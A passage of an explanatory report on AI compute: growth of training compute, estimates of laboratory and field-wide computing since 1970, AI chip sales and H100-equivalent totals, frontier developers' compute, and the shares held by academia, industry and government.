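| Sevilla and colleagues, regular systems | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3-fold |
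| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale systems | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3-fold |

Both studies found that compute grew slowly until about 2010 and much faster afterwards. The large-scale group in the 2022 study consists of systems that large companies trained with far more compute than was usual at the time, starting with AlphaGo, a Go program from late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out these systems by eye and then chose a statistical cutoff that gave a similar selection. Other cutoffs changed the doubling time only slightly, but the researchers were not confident that the systems form a separate group.

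The studies' estimates of growth after 2012 differ mainly because they cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to roughly OpenAI's period, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Growth then slowed. Sevilla and colleagues cite a calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Had OpenAI's trend continued over the 31 months between the two systems, compute would have increased about 550-fold.

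AlphaGo Zero was also a poor starting point for a forecast. Most of its compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which made its total unusually large for 2017. Epoch AI found in 2024 that compute for the largest models had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018 when it excluded AlphaGo Zero and a related program, and 3.3-fold when it included them.

### Current growth and the largest known training run

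The 2022 study's dataset became Epoch AI's database, which has since grown to more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is four- to sixfold.

This rate fits other data. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 5.2-fold a year.

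Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100 chips would need nearly five months to perform that many operations.

If the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Either growth has slowed, or developers have trained larger models without publishing enough for a reliable estimate. The second explanation is probably at least partly true, so the record is best treated as a minimum.

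### What the series leaves out

The systems in these datasets are not a random sample of AI research. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists a training cost of over $1 million as one of several grounds for calling a model notable, which selects some models for high compute, the quantity the series is meant to measure. Work that uses less compute can matter just as much. In 2014, researchers used no more compute than AlexNet had to introduce generative adversarial networks, which became a very influential method for producing realistic images.

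Coverage is also uneven. As of June 2026, Epoch AI's database had 3,306 models from after 2010 but only 215 from before, most of which its staff found in textbooks and reviews. It excludes hand-written programs, including the expert systems that attracted so much money in the 1980s, because nobody trained them. OpenAI saw little effect of the AI winters on training compute, but a series that omits expert systems, the main commercial AI technology of the 1980s, is weak evidence about their boom and bust.

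Secrecy is the main problem for recent models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Analysts have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comment that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to estimate the compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Only 38% of the models in the database have any figure for training compute.

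#### Final runs and other research compute

Even an accurate compute figure for a model covers only the training run that produced it, not the experiments and failed runs that came before. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu matched reported R&D compute spending to models released about three months later. They converted each model's FLOP into dollars, assuming a chip rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the company's video models, the share falls to 12.2%.

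OpenAI's share is uncertain too. Epoch AI assumed that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At the same hourly prices, that run could have cost from $130 million to $1.2 billion. The central estimate for all of OpenAI's final training runs that year was about $500 million.

Multiplying the cost of a developer's final training runs by 4 to 10 gives a rough estimate of its spending on R&D compute. The multiplier is probably smaller when compute is measured in operations instead of dollars, because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

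### Reconstructing a laboratory's computing

Records of AI chip sales cover only recent years. For earlier decades, the computing available to a laboratory can be estimated from its machines:

operations per year = speed of the machines × seconds in use

If the machines are unknown, a budget can take their place:

operations per year = yearly spending on machines × years they last × speed per dollar × seconds in use

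Annual spending multiplied by the machines' lifespan in years gives the value of the equipment installed at one time. Speed per dollar must be in the prices of the period, so the budget needs no correction for inflation.

The speeds, machine prices and hours of use in the examples below are round assumptions, not figures from the laboratories' records. The unit of compute is the instruction, one basic step of a program, because most early AI programs compared and moved symbols and did little decimal arithmetic.

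#### MIT around 1970

MIT's AI laboratory had a PDP-10, a large computer that many people shared, and an older PDP-6. Suppose that the two ran 600,000 instructions per second between them and were busy for half the year, or 15.8 million seconds:

600,000 × 15.8 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^12 instructions per year

If the machines had a combined speed of between 400,000 and 900,000 instructions per second and were busy for between a quarter and nine-tenths of the year, they executed between 3 × 10^12 and 2.6 × 10^13 instructions that year. Some of those instructions were for text editing and other work that was not AI research.

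The budget gives a similar result. The AI share of Project MAC was about $770,000 a year in the mid-1960s. Suppose that the laboratory still had that much in 1970 and spent a fifth of it on machines that lasted five years. It would then have had $770,000 worth of equipment. If $800,000 bought a PDP-10 with its memory, and that machine ran 400,000 instructions per second, each dollar bought half an instruction per second:

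$770,000 × 0.5 × 15.8 million ≈ 6 × 10^12 instructions per year

If the share spent on machines and the speed per dollar could each be wrong by a factor of two, and hours of use vary as before, the estimate ranges from 8 × 10^11 to 4 × 10^13. With the much lower estimate of $125,000 a year for MIT's AI funding, the central figure falls to 10^12. The list of machines is the better basis because it requires fewer guesses. The two results are not independent, since both assume the same hours of use and similar speeds.

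#### Carnegie Mellon around 1990

By 1990, many researchers had their own workstation, so a laboratory's computing was spread over hundreds of desks. Suppose that Carnegie Mellon's AI researchers had 200 workstations, each running 10 million instructions per second, and that research programs kept them busy for a tenth of the year, or 3.15 million seconds:

200 × 10 million × 3.15 million = 6.3 × 10^15 instructions per year

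The number of workstations, their speed and their hours of use could each be wrong by a factor of two, which gives a range of 8 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16. This is wider than the range for MIT because a desktop machine may have done almost nothing at night, whereas a shared computer usually had people waiting to use it.

Carnegie Mellon also had Warp, a parallel computer rated at 100 million FLOP per second. Running at a fifth of that speed for half the year, it would have added about 3 × 10^14 operations, or 5%, to the total. That was little compared with the workstations' combined compute, but a lot for someone training one neural network.

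#### Laboratories' computing compared with training runs

These totals were far larger than the compute used in training runs of the time. Sevilla and colleagues' trend line for systems from before 2010 implies that a typical notable system took about 3 × 10^7 FLOP to train in 1970 and 8 × 10^10 in 1990. MIT's machines could have repeated such a run almost 300,000 times in a year, and Carnegie Mellon's nearly 80,000 times. In 2024, by contrast, final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

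Between 1970 and 2024, training compute therefore grew by a factor of roughly 9,000 to 80,000 more than the computing of a leading laboratory, with the range reflecting the uncertainty about MIT's machines. Most AI researchers in 1970 wrote their programs by hand, and those who trained systems used very little of the available computing. Using training runs to measure the growth of all AI computing since then would overstate it by about 20% a year.

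### The whole field in 1970 and 1990

Estimates for the whole field are even rougher. If in 1970 the United States had the equivalent of ten laboratories like MIT's, their machines together ran about 10^14 instructions a year.

For 1990, the budget method can start from the $274 million that the US government spent on AI in 1988. If a tenth of that went to machines each year, and the machines lasted four years, the equipment in use would have cost about $110 million. If it consisted of $15,000 workstations like those in the Carnegie Mellon example, used for the same number of hours, it would have executed about 2.3 × 10^17 instructions a year. An H100 performs that many operations in about four minutes at its rated speed, although its operations are simpler than some of a workstation's instructions.

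Both totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the 1990 total leaves out company-funded research. They imply that the field's computing grew about 2,300-fold in 20 years, doubling about every 21 months. If the true growth was up to ten times larger or smaller, the doubling time was between 17 and 31 months. That range is too wide to show whether the field's computing grew faster or slower than Moore's law.

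## Chip sales, data centers and the compute of the whole field

The AI field's total computing power is much easier to estimate for recent years than for 1970 or 1990, because a few companies now design nearly all AI chips and most of them publish accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses these accounts to estimate how many chips of each type the designers have sold and how much computing power the chips provide. Its estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers.

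### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, the largest seller, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = hardware revenue × chip type's share of revenue ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products every quarter. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services. It divides the hardware revenue among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, and takes prices from press reports and analysts.

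In the year to January 2024, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $38.9 billion. Suppose that 97% of it came from hardware, that the H100 brought in 80% of that, and that the average H100 cost $30,700:

$38.9 billion × 0.97 × 0.80 ÷ $30,700 ≈ 980,000 chips

Prices were uncertain that year because H100s were scarce. At $35,000 each the result would be 860,000 chips, and at $27,000 it would be 1.1 million.

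Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. The earlier estimate by You and colleagues was 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two totals differ by only 2%, but because a Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, the estimate implies about 7% less computing power than Huang's figures. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells rather than 3 million because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

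Google does not sell most of its AI chips, called TPUs, so its revenue can't be used to count them. It buys them from Broadcom, which oversees their production. Broadcom's revenue from AI products was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and about two-thirds of that came from custom chips. Subtracting Meta's spending on custom chips leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google's TPUs. To find the price of each type of TPU, You and colleagues estimate its manufacturing cost and add Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

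Estimates of computing power can depend more on the assumed mix of chip models than on the number of chips. In January 2026 You and colleagues revised their model, mainly because experts told them that Google had switched to newer TPUs faster than they had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

Amazon's chips were the hardest to count. You et al. first estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. They based this on the size of two data center campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, which they guessed held about half of the chips. Amazon then disclosed a total of 1.4 million by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the first estimate was almost 80% too high. Epoch AI now relies mainly on Amazon's disclosure.

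For Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, Epoch AI combines outside estimates, which ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips for 2025. Nvidia's chips make up about two-thirds of the world total, so errors in the Huawei or Amazon estimates have a limited effect on that total. Most estimates for individual chips and quarters have a 90% interval spanning about a factor of two.

### From chips to operations per year

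Chips differ too much in speed to add up directly, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of an H100

The rated speed is the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its peak, which is 1,979 trillion for an H100. By this measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, a Trainium2 as 0.66 and Google's TPUv7 as 2.3. Chips handle 8-bit numbers, which take up eight binary digits, about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, for which the H100's rated speed is about 1,000 trillion operations per second.

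A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. If an H100 achieves 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, it performs:

(1.979 × 10^15) × (3.15 × 10^7) × 0.40 ≈ 2.5 × 10^22 operations per year

With 16-bit numbers, it would perform half as many. The 40% figure is typical of large training runs but probably too high for chips in general, since some sit idle when demand is low.

Chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were probably in operation at the end of 2025. Running for a year at between 20% and 40% of their rated speed, they would perform 2 × 10^29 to 4 × 10^29 operations. The rough estimate for 1990, based on US government funding, was 2.3 × 10^17 instructions, so the field's computing has grown about a trillionfold in 35 years, doubling about every 10.5 months on average. Even if the 1990 figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the doubling time would still be between 9.5 and 11.5 months. Some of the growth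 comes from counting smaller operations, because an 8-bit multiplication is simpler than many of a 1990 workstation's instructions.

### Growth since 2019

Epoch AI has published several growth rates, not all of which measure the same thing. It estimated early on that the installed computing power of Nvidia's chips alone had doubled about every 10 months since 2019. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (January 2026) covers all the chip designers Epoch AI tracked and reports growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

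Feedbagel's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes Epoch AI as explaining that it fitted this trend to the computing power sold each quarter. Headlines described the trend as growth in the world's computing capacity, which sounds like the total available rather than quarterly sales.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

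| Period | What grew | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Installed computing power of Nvidia chips (stock) | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| 2022 to 2025 | Computing power sold per quarter (flow) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 2023 | Computing power sold per quarter (flow) | about 6-fold | under 5 months |
| From 2024 | Computing power sold per quarter (flow) | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |

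The January and October results are consistent. One year of sixfold growth and two years of 2.5-fold growth give a 37.5-fold increase, an average of 3.3-fold a year. But that average includes a one-time surge, so it was a poor basis for a forecast. Over three years, growth of 3.3-fold a year gives a 36-fold increase, while 2.5-fold a year gives a 16-fold increase.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year also fits the financial data. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year, so spending on chips must have grown by about 70% a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7), which is close to recent growth in the large cloud companies' capital expenditure.

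Growth may have slowed further during 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the end of July, so the slowdown may only be a pause between generations. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, when they reached 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

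The total stock has grown faster than sales since 2024, because it was still small when the surge began. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the stock at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, three times the level of a year earlier, and says that additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those in 2024. These figures imply the following history:

| Period | Added (million H100e) | Total at the end (million H100e) |
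|---|---|---|
| Up to 2023 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 |

The stock grew nearly fourfold in 2024 and threefold in 2025. If additions in 2026 are 2.5 times those in 2025, they will come to about 33 million H100e, and the total will pass 50 million by the end of the year.

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or been retired. This hardly matters for now, since chips sold before 2024 make up less than a tenth of the 20 million. It would matter more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would be a larger share of the total.

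Records set by single data centers are a poor substitute for sales figures. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than sales have grown. In November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100e. That is about 3% of the world total of 50 million, so one company can set a new record without much change in the whole field.

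### Four totals for the end of 2025

Published totals for the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 range from 12 to 20 million H100 equivalents. Most of the differences come from cutoff dates, revisions and the time it takes to install chips.

| Published | Total (million H100e) | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, by Epoch AI | over 15 | Sales, with Nvidia's only up to October 2025 |
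| 2026, by Stanford HAI | 17.1 | Sales up to about October 2025, after revisions |
| May 2026, by Epoch AI | about 20 | Sales up to December 2025 |
| May 2026, by Epoch AI | about 16 (or 12) | Chips in operation in December 2025 |

Epoch AI published the first total when it launched the database on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ended in October 2025. Later in January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, which added up to 1 million H100e.

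Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million H100e fits a similar cutoff date. By Epoch AI's May figures, designers had sold about 16 million H100e by the end of September and 20 million by the end of December, an increase of about 1.3 million a month. That rate implies 17.3 million by the end of October. Stanford HAI reports the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.3-fold a year, so its total almost certainly comes from the same database. None of the totals is an independent check on the others.

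The figure of 16 million in operation is based on a lag of one quarter between a chip's sale and its use. With a lag of two quarters, the figure is 12 million. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, well before they reach a data center. In early 2025, overheating also delayed many Blackwell systems for months after delivery. One quarter is therefore a reasonable guess for the average, but little direct evidence supports it.

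Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also gives a figure of 20 million, but for the number of chips sold by late 2025, regardless of speed. The two figures match by coincidence. Google and Amazon sold or deployed many chips slower than an H100, and Nvidia sold several million that are much faster.

### OpenAI's computing power, step by step

Sales figures show how much computing power exists but not who uses it. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its own capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure to H100 equivalents (H100e) in four steps.

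1. *Find the power of the computing equipment.* A data center also uses power for cooling and other purposes. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment. Otherwise, the equipment's share would be smaller by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. After adjustments for this, for rounding and for possible errors in the disclosure, the median is 1,950 megawatts.
2. *Estimate the mix of chips.* OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips in 2025 and rented most of them for several years at a time. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier.
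3. *Divide the power among the chips.* Including its share of the server and other equipment, a Hopper chip needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell chip about 2,090.
4. *Convert the chips to H100e.* A Hopper chip counts as 1 and a Blackwell chip as 2.53.

In a simplified version with 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip, this mix of 2.48 chips needs about 4,240 watts and provides 4.01 H100e. One megawatt then supports 945 H100e, and:

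1,950 megawatts × 945 H100e per megawatt ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model includes some older, less efficient A100s and estimates 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The largest risk to this estimate is misreading what the 1.9-gigawatt power figure covers. If it covered whole data centers, the result would be just over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

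OpenAI's spending provides a second estimate that does not depend on the power figure. Epoch AI uses the company's yearly cloud bills to estimate its rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the hourly price of using an H100e. This gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 (interval 1.14 million to 2.41 million), which is 6% below the estimate from power.

The implied price is also plausible. If spending grew steadily from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, it reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. For 1.64 million H100e, that would be about $1.70 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI found long-term contract prices of $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025, and it estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 in 2024.

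The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck. For 2024, Epoch AI prefers the power figure because OpenAI disclosed it for a specific date, whereas a yearly spending total has to be converted into a rate for December.

### Other developers and their share of the world total

Epoch AI's estimates for the other leading developers rely on less direct evidence.

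| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

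SpaceXAI's figure is the most certain because the company has disclosed how many chips it has. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Colossus 2 had at least 110,000 Blackwell chips, or 278,000 H100e. Most of the rest of the company's compute was probably rented.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is an OpenAI memo to investors that put it at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. OpenAI had an interest in making its lead look large, yet Anthropic's 2025 computing spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even larger lead. Spending could exaggerate the lead, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and it uses many Google and Amazon chips that cost less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana gave Anthropic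 about 470,000 H100e, so a total above 1 million H100e for the company is plausible.

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on how their parent companies divide up their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which about 3.4 million were in operation. It has said that roughly half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

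3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Meta had about 1.7 million H100e of its own in operation and used much of that to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI assumes that Meta's AI laboratory got about half, but says that anything from a third to 80% is plausible.

Together, the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 38% of the 16 million in operation, or 51% if there were only 12 million. OpenAI alone had 11% to 15%. The five developers' combined computing power grew 4.2-fold during the year, while the world's grew about threefold, so their share a year earlier was probably about 27%.

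Cloud customers, smaller AI developers, recommendation systems, and models for images, biology and robotics used the rest. Growth in world compute is therefore a poor measure of growth at the leading developers, whose compute grew considerably faster in 2025.

Counts of compute by owner differ greatly from counts by user. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Adding owners' and users' totals would count many chips twice. Chips can also move from one user to another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, so about 280,000 H100e that counted toward SpaceXAI's total at the end of 2025 now count toward Anthropic's.

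### Research compute and serving users

All these figures include the chips used to answer users' questions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, with a larger share for research in 2024. An even split of the 1.74 million H100e would leave about 870,000 for research. The payments to Microsoft in OpenAI's accounts suggest a research share of 62%, or 1.1 million H100e.

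The research share also depends on which chips count as OpenAI's. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, because OpenAI doesn't pay for them or control them. Including them may raise the total by as much as 25%. Since all of them serve users, an increase of that size would lower OpenAI's research share from 50% to 40% without any change in its research. Epoch AI does include the chips that cloud companies use to run Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

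The evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says is mostly shared AI research and development. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90% of OpenAI's R&D expense. Google gets more computing per dollar because it uses its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. From these facts, Epoch AI infers that DeepMind used on the order of 1 million H100e for research, but the expense also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

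If all five developers used between half and two-thirds of their compute for research and training, those uses would take up 3.1 million to 4.1 million H100e, or about a fifth to a quarter of the 16 million in operation. The research share of all AI compute would be higher, because smaller companies, universities and Chinese developers also do research, but no published figure covers them.

These figures are for the end of the year, but the amount of research done during a year depends on the average computing power over that year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at a steady percentage rate from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100e, it averaged about 900,000 during 2025. At 40% of rated speed, that is about 2.2 × 10^28 operations. Half of them were for research, which would have been enough for about 20 training runs the size of Grok 4's, the largest known. Using the year-end figure would nearly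 double these estimates.

### How the unit changes the trend

OpenAI's growth in 2025 looks very different in dollars, gigawatts and H100e.

| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on cloud computing during the year | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4-fold | 9.5 months |
| Power at the end of the year | 0.6 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
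| Computing power at the end of the year | 384,000 H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |

Computing power grows faster than power use or spending because newer chips perform more operations per watt and per dollar. Spending also appears to grow more slowly because it is a total for the whole year, which only partly reflects growth in the last months.

Even H100e can understate growth in what the chips can do, because it measures only how fast they calculate. A chip that runs a language model also has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and large models need several chips that constantly exchange data. For this work, memory and the connections between chips often matter more than rated speed.

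Totals in H100 equivalents (H100e) don't account for memory. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's H200 as 1 H100e, the same as an H100, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. If a company replaced all its H100s with H200s, its total in H100e would not change, although its chips would have 76% more memory and could run larger models or serve more users at once. A Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100 but counts as only 0.66 H100e.

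Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to account for these differences. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index covers memory and communication between chips as well as speed. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year (doubling every 5.5 months), while its rated 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold (doubling every 8.7 months). If both rates continued for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and rated computing power less than 7-fold.

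Agents benefit more from new chips because they work on long tasks and have to keep a lot of earlier text in memory. The result would be different for short questions or for training. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* measures how much work the world's AI chips could do if they all ran the same open model, Kimi K2.6. This measure is easier to picture than an index, but it depends on the model and task length.

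Estimating the growth of research compute requires both growth rates, because developers now use chips both to train models and to run agents that help with research. Suppose that a laboratory uses 80% of its research compute for training and experiments and 20% for agents, and that its chips improve and grow in number at the same rate as the world's. Weighting the two growth rates by these shares gives 2.6^0.8 × 4.6^0.2, or about 2.9-fold growth a year. If agents used half of the laboratory's research compute, growth would be about 3.5-fold a year.

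## Comparing academia, industry and government

Universities, companies and governments keep different records of their AI research, so each sector's share of the field can vary widely depending on which records are used. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 attributes 68.1% of 2024 AI papers with known affiliations to academia, 12.4% to government institutions, 11.5% to industry and 4.6% to nonprofits. But of the 95 notable AI models it lists for 2025, companies working without universities made 87 (91.6%), and universities working without companies made one.

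### What papers and models each miss

Paper counts understate industry's share because they leave out secret work and give no extra weight to very large projects. Counts of notable models overstate it, because a model can qualify as notable for its high training cost, which few universities can afford. A university group that invents a better training method or proves a theorem adds to the paper count but usually not to the model count.

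The count of one academic model also understates what universities did in 2025, because it leaves out five joint models that are listed in a separate category. Tsinghua University contributed to four notable models that year and the University of Illinois to three.

The paper shares are imprecise because they leave out papers with unknown affiliations. About 39% of AI papers from 2024 have no known country, mostly because the author's institution is missing. If the same papers also lack a sector, industry's share of all papers could be anywhere from 7%, if companies wrote none of them, to 46%, if companies wrote them all. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share may well be above 11.5%, because company researchers often publish only preprints.

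Sources may also assign the same institution to different sectors. Stanford HAI attributes 25.1% of China's AI papers to government institutions, and many of those papers may come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization that also runs a university. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the academy as an academic institution.

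### Industry's share of papers

Joint papers by companies and universities have become more common since about 2017, and every count needs a rule for classifying them. For example, a count might include 60 papers by universities alone, 10 by companies alone, and 30 by the two together.

| Rule | Industry's share |
|---|---|
| Company authors only | 10% |
| Half credit for joint papers | 25% |
| Joint papers count once for each sector, then shares scaled to 100% | 31% |
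| At least one company author | 40% |

By the last rule, industry's share of papers at leading AI conferences rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences. They found that the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, but was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

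The share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences also rose and then fell. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) puts it at 0.6% in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The study suggests that companies are turning to cheaper and faster ways to publish, and that the decline does not necessarily mean less industry research.

Coakley and colleagues write that the number of industry papers has fallen since the peak, but their chart shows only each sector's share of papers. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so a sector could lose a quarter of its share over a few years and still publish more papers.

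Industry's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers fell faster, from 17 papers for 2021 to six for 2024. These counts must exclude papers that companies wrote with other sectors, because Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five. Some of the fall may therefore reflect more joint work with those sectors rather than less company research. The 2024 list may also change, since its papers have had little time to collect citations.

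### Where new PhDs take jobs

The jobs new PhDs take are better evidence of where researchers are going. In the United States and Canada, about 21% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2004. Stanford HAI gives yearly figures starting in 2010, taken from the Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey of university departments.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
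| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 63% |
| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 72% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

From 2010 to 2024, industry hired 2,263 of these graduates, academia 1,051 and government 77. Academia's share fell from 47% in 2010 to 33% in 2024, but the number it hired doubled. Since 2022, academia has taken 66 of the 80 additional graduates.

These shares leave out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or had some other outcome. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) includes them in the total, which lowers industry's share to 44.4% for 2010 and 65.7% for 2019. The 2024 share, calculated in roughly the same way, is 62.75%. The 77% share for 2022 leaves these graduates out, so comparing it with the 2024 share would exaggerate the recent fall.

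Stanford HAI says that fall challenges the idea of a brain drain from universities. Newer data for all of computing make this less certain. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, industry's share of new US computing PhDs fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Its share of new AI PhDs may have followed the same pattern.

Missing answers could easily hide changes of this size. Of the 2,093 new US computing PhDs in the 2025 survey, 935 went to industry and 578 had no known job type, so industry's true share could be anywhere from 45% to 72%. The survey also records only the first job, so someone who spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher and then joins OpenAI is still counted under academia.

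### Who owns AI supercomputers

Ownership of computing has shifted further toward companies than employment has. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system had to use AI chips and have at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time.

Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%, and mixed ownership made up the rest. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, and that of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years.

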